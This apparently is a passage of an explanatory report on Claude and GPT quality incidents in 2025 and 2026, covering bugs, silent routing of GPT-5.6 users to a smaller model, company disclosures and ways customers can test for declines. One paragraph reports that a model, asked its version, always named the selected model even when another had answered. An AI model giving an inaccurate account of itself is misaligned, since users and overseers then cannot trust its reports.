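| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | User complaints | Reversed the change, added a test |
| Claude: faulty token selection | 26 August to 12 September 2025 | User complaints | Switched to an exact search |
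| Claude Code: lower effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | User complaints | Raised the default again |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | User complaints | Fixed the bug |
| Claude Code: word limit | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Broader evaluations | Removed the limit |
| GPT-5.6 Terra: malformed replies | 14 August 2026, about ten hours | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5.6: replies from GPT-5.5-mini | Complaints from 10 July to late August 2026 | Users' traffic records | Released a fix, kept deliberate limits |

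These dates leave out delays and gaps in the fixes. Anthropic began correcting the routing on 4 September 2025, but the fix took about two more weeks to reach every platform. It stopped the token-selection fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 by 5 September and only later found that Claude Opus 3 was also affected. Some GPT-5.6 users were still getting the smaller model after OpenAI released its fix.

Anthropic first gave public dates for the 2025 bugs on 9 September, in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page. It published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the misrouting began. In 2026, it published its explanation 50 days after lowering the reasoning effort. Both times, it said that early complaints had been hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and that detailed user reports had helped it find the faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent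 Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the 2025 faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, welcomed the amount of detail, though he wrote that the company had had "a very bad month". Kellogg also appreciated the details but called them "the minimum level of transparency" and thought customers deserved more.

Anthropic denied in 2025 that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and said in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. These denials are compatible with the evidence, but they are narrow. Anthropic deliberately chose a lower effort setting for Claude Code, knowing from its own tests that the results would be slightly worse. It explained the choice to users within Claude Code at the time, and after the investigation it reset all subscribers' usage limits.

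OpenAI gave its critics less information. A novelist in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?* complained that there had been "no official announcement or explanation". Subscribers also wanted to know how many people the switching had affected, whether replies from the smaller model counted against their Pro allowance, and whether they would get refunds. OpenAI's final reply in the main thread addressed none of this. The company was similarly brief about an earlier decline. According to AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (2026), the head of OpenAI's coding tool Codex acknowledged in a post on X on 15 May that GPT-5.5 had been performing worse for some users.

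Anthropic has published explanations of more faults, but this doesn't show that its service is less reliable, because the number published depends on what each company chooses to disclose as well as on how often its software fails.

### What an outsider could check

The simplest check is the label that ChatGPT attaches to a reply. In *Web & Mobile App*, a subscriber who had selected GPT-5.5 Pro hovered over the retry button and saw that GPT-5.3 mini had answered. But the labels aren't dependable. A user in the LyraHalewick thread found that the phone app labeled a message GPT-5.5 while the website labeled it GPT-5.4. In August, another user found that the label still showed GPT-5.6 Sol on replies from GPT-5.5-mini.

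The traffic record or a data export is better evidence because it lists the selected and resolved models separately. It still depends on what OpenAI's servers report, and OpenAI hadn't told the subscribers who asked exactly what "resolved" meant. Asking the model which version it is helps little. The user who compared the phone app with the website asked at least 20 times, and the model always named the selected version, regardless of the label.

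A customer can check quality directly by saving a set of tasks with clear right answers and running it regularly. The set has to be large enough to distinguish a real decline from random variation. If a model usually passes 80 of 100 independent tasks, a score of 76 is within ordinary variation, while 65 is nearly four standard deviations below the usual score. One subscriber in the *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* thread compared five ChatGPT modes without knowing which was which and ranked Pro last, but the test used only one prompt, so the result could easily be due to chance.

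Tests should go through the product the customer uses. Someone testing Claude through the API in March 2026 would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code was losing its reasoning. Running the same tasks through both the product and the API can help locate a fault. If only the product gets worse, the likely cause is its harness or default settings. If both get worse, the cause is probably the model or the servers that run it.

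Some tests should also resemble long working sessions. To catch Claude Code's deletion bug, a tester would have had to start a task, leave it for more than an hour, and then send several more messages that depended on Claude's new reasoning. Recording the time, software version, effort setting and stop reason for each run would help the company's engineers compare a sudden drop with their list of recent changes.
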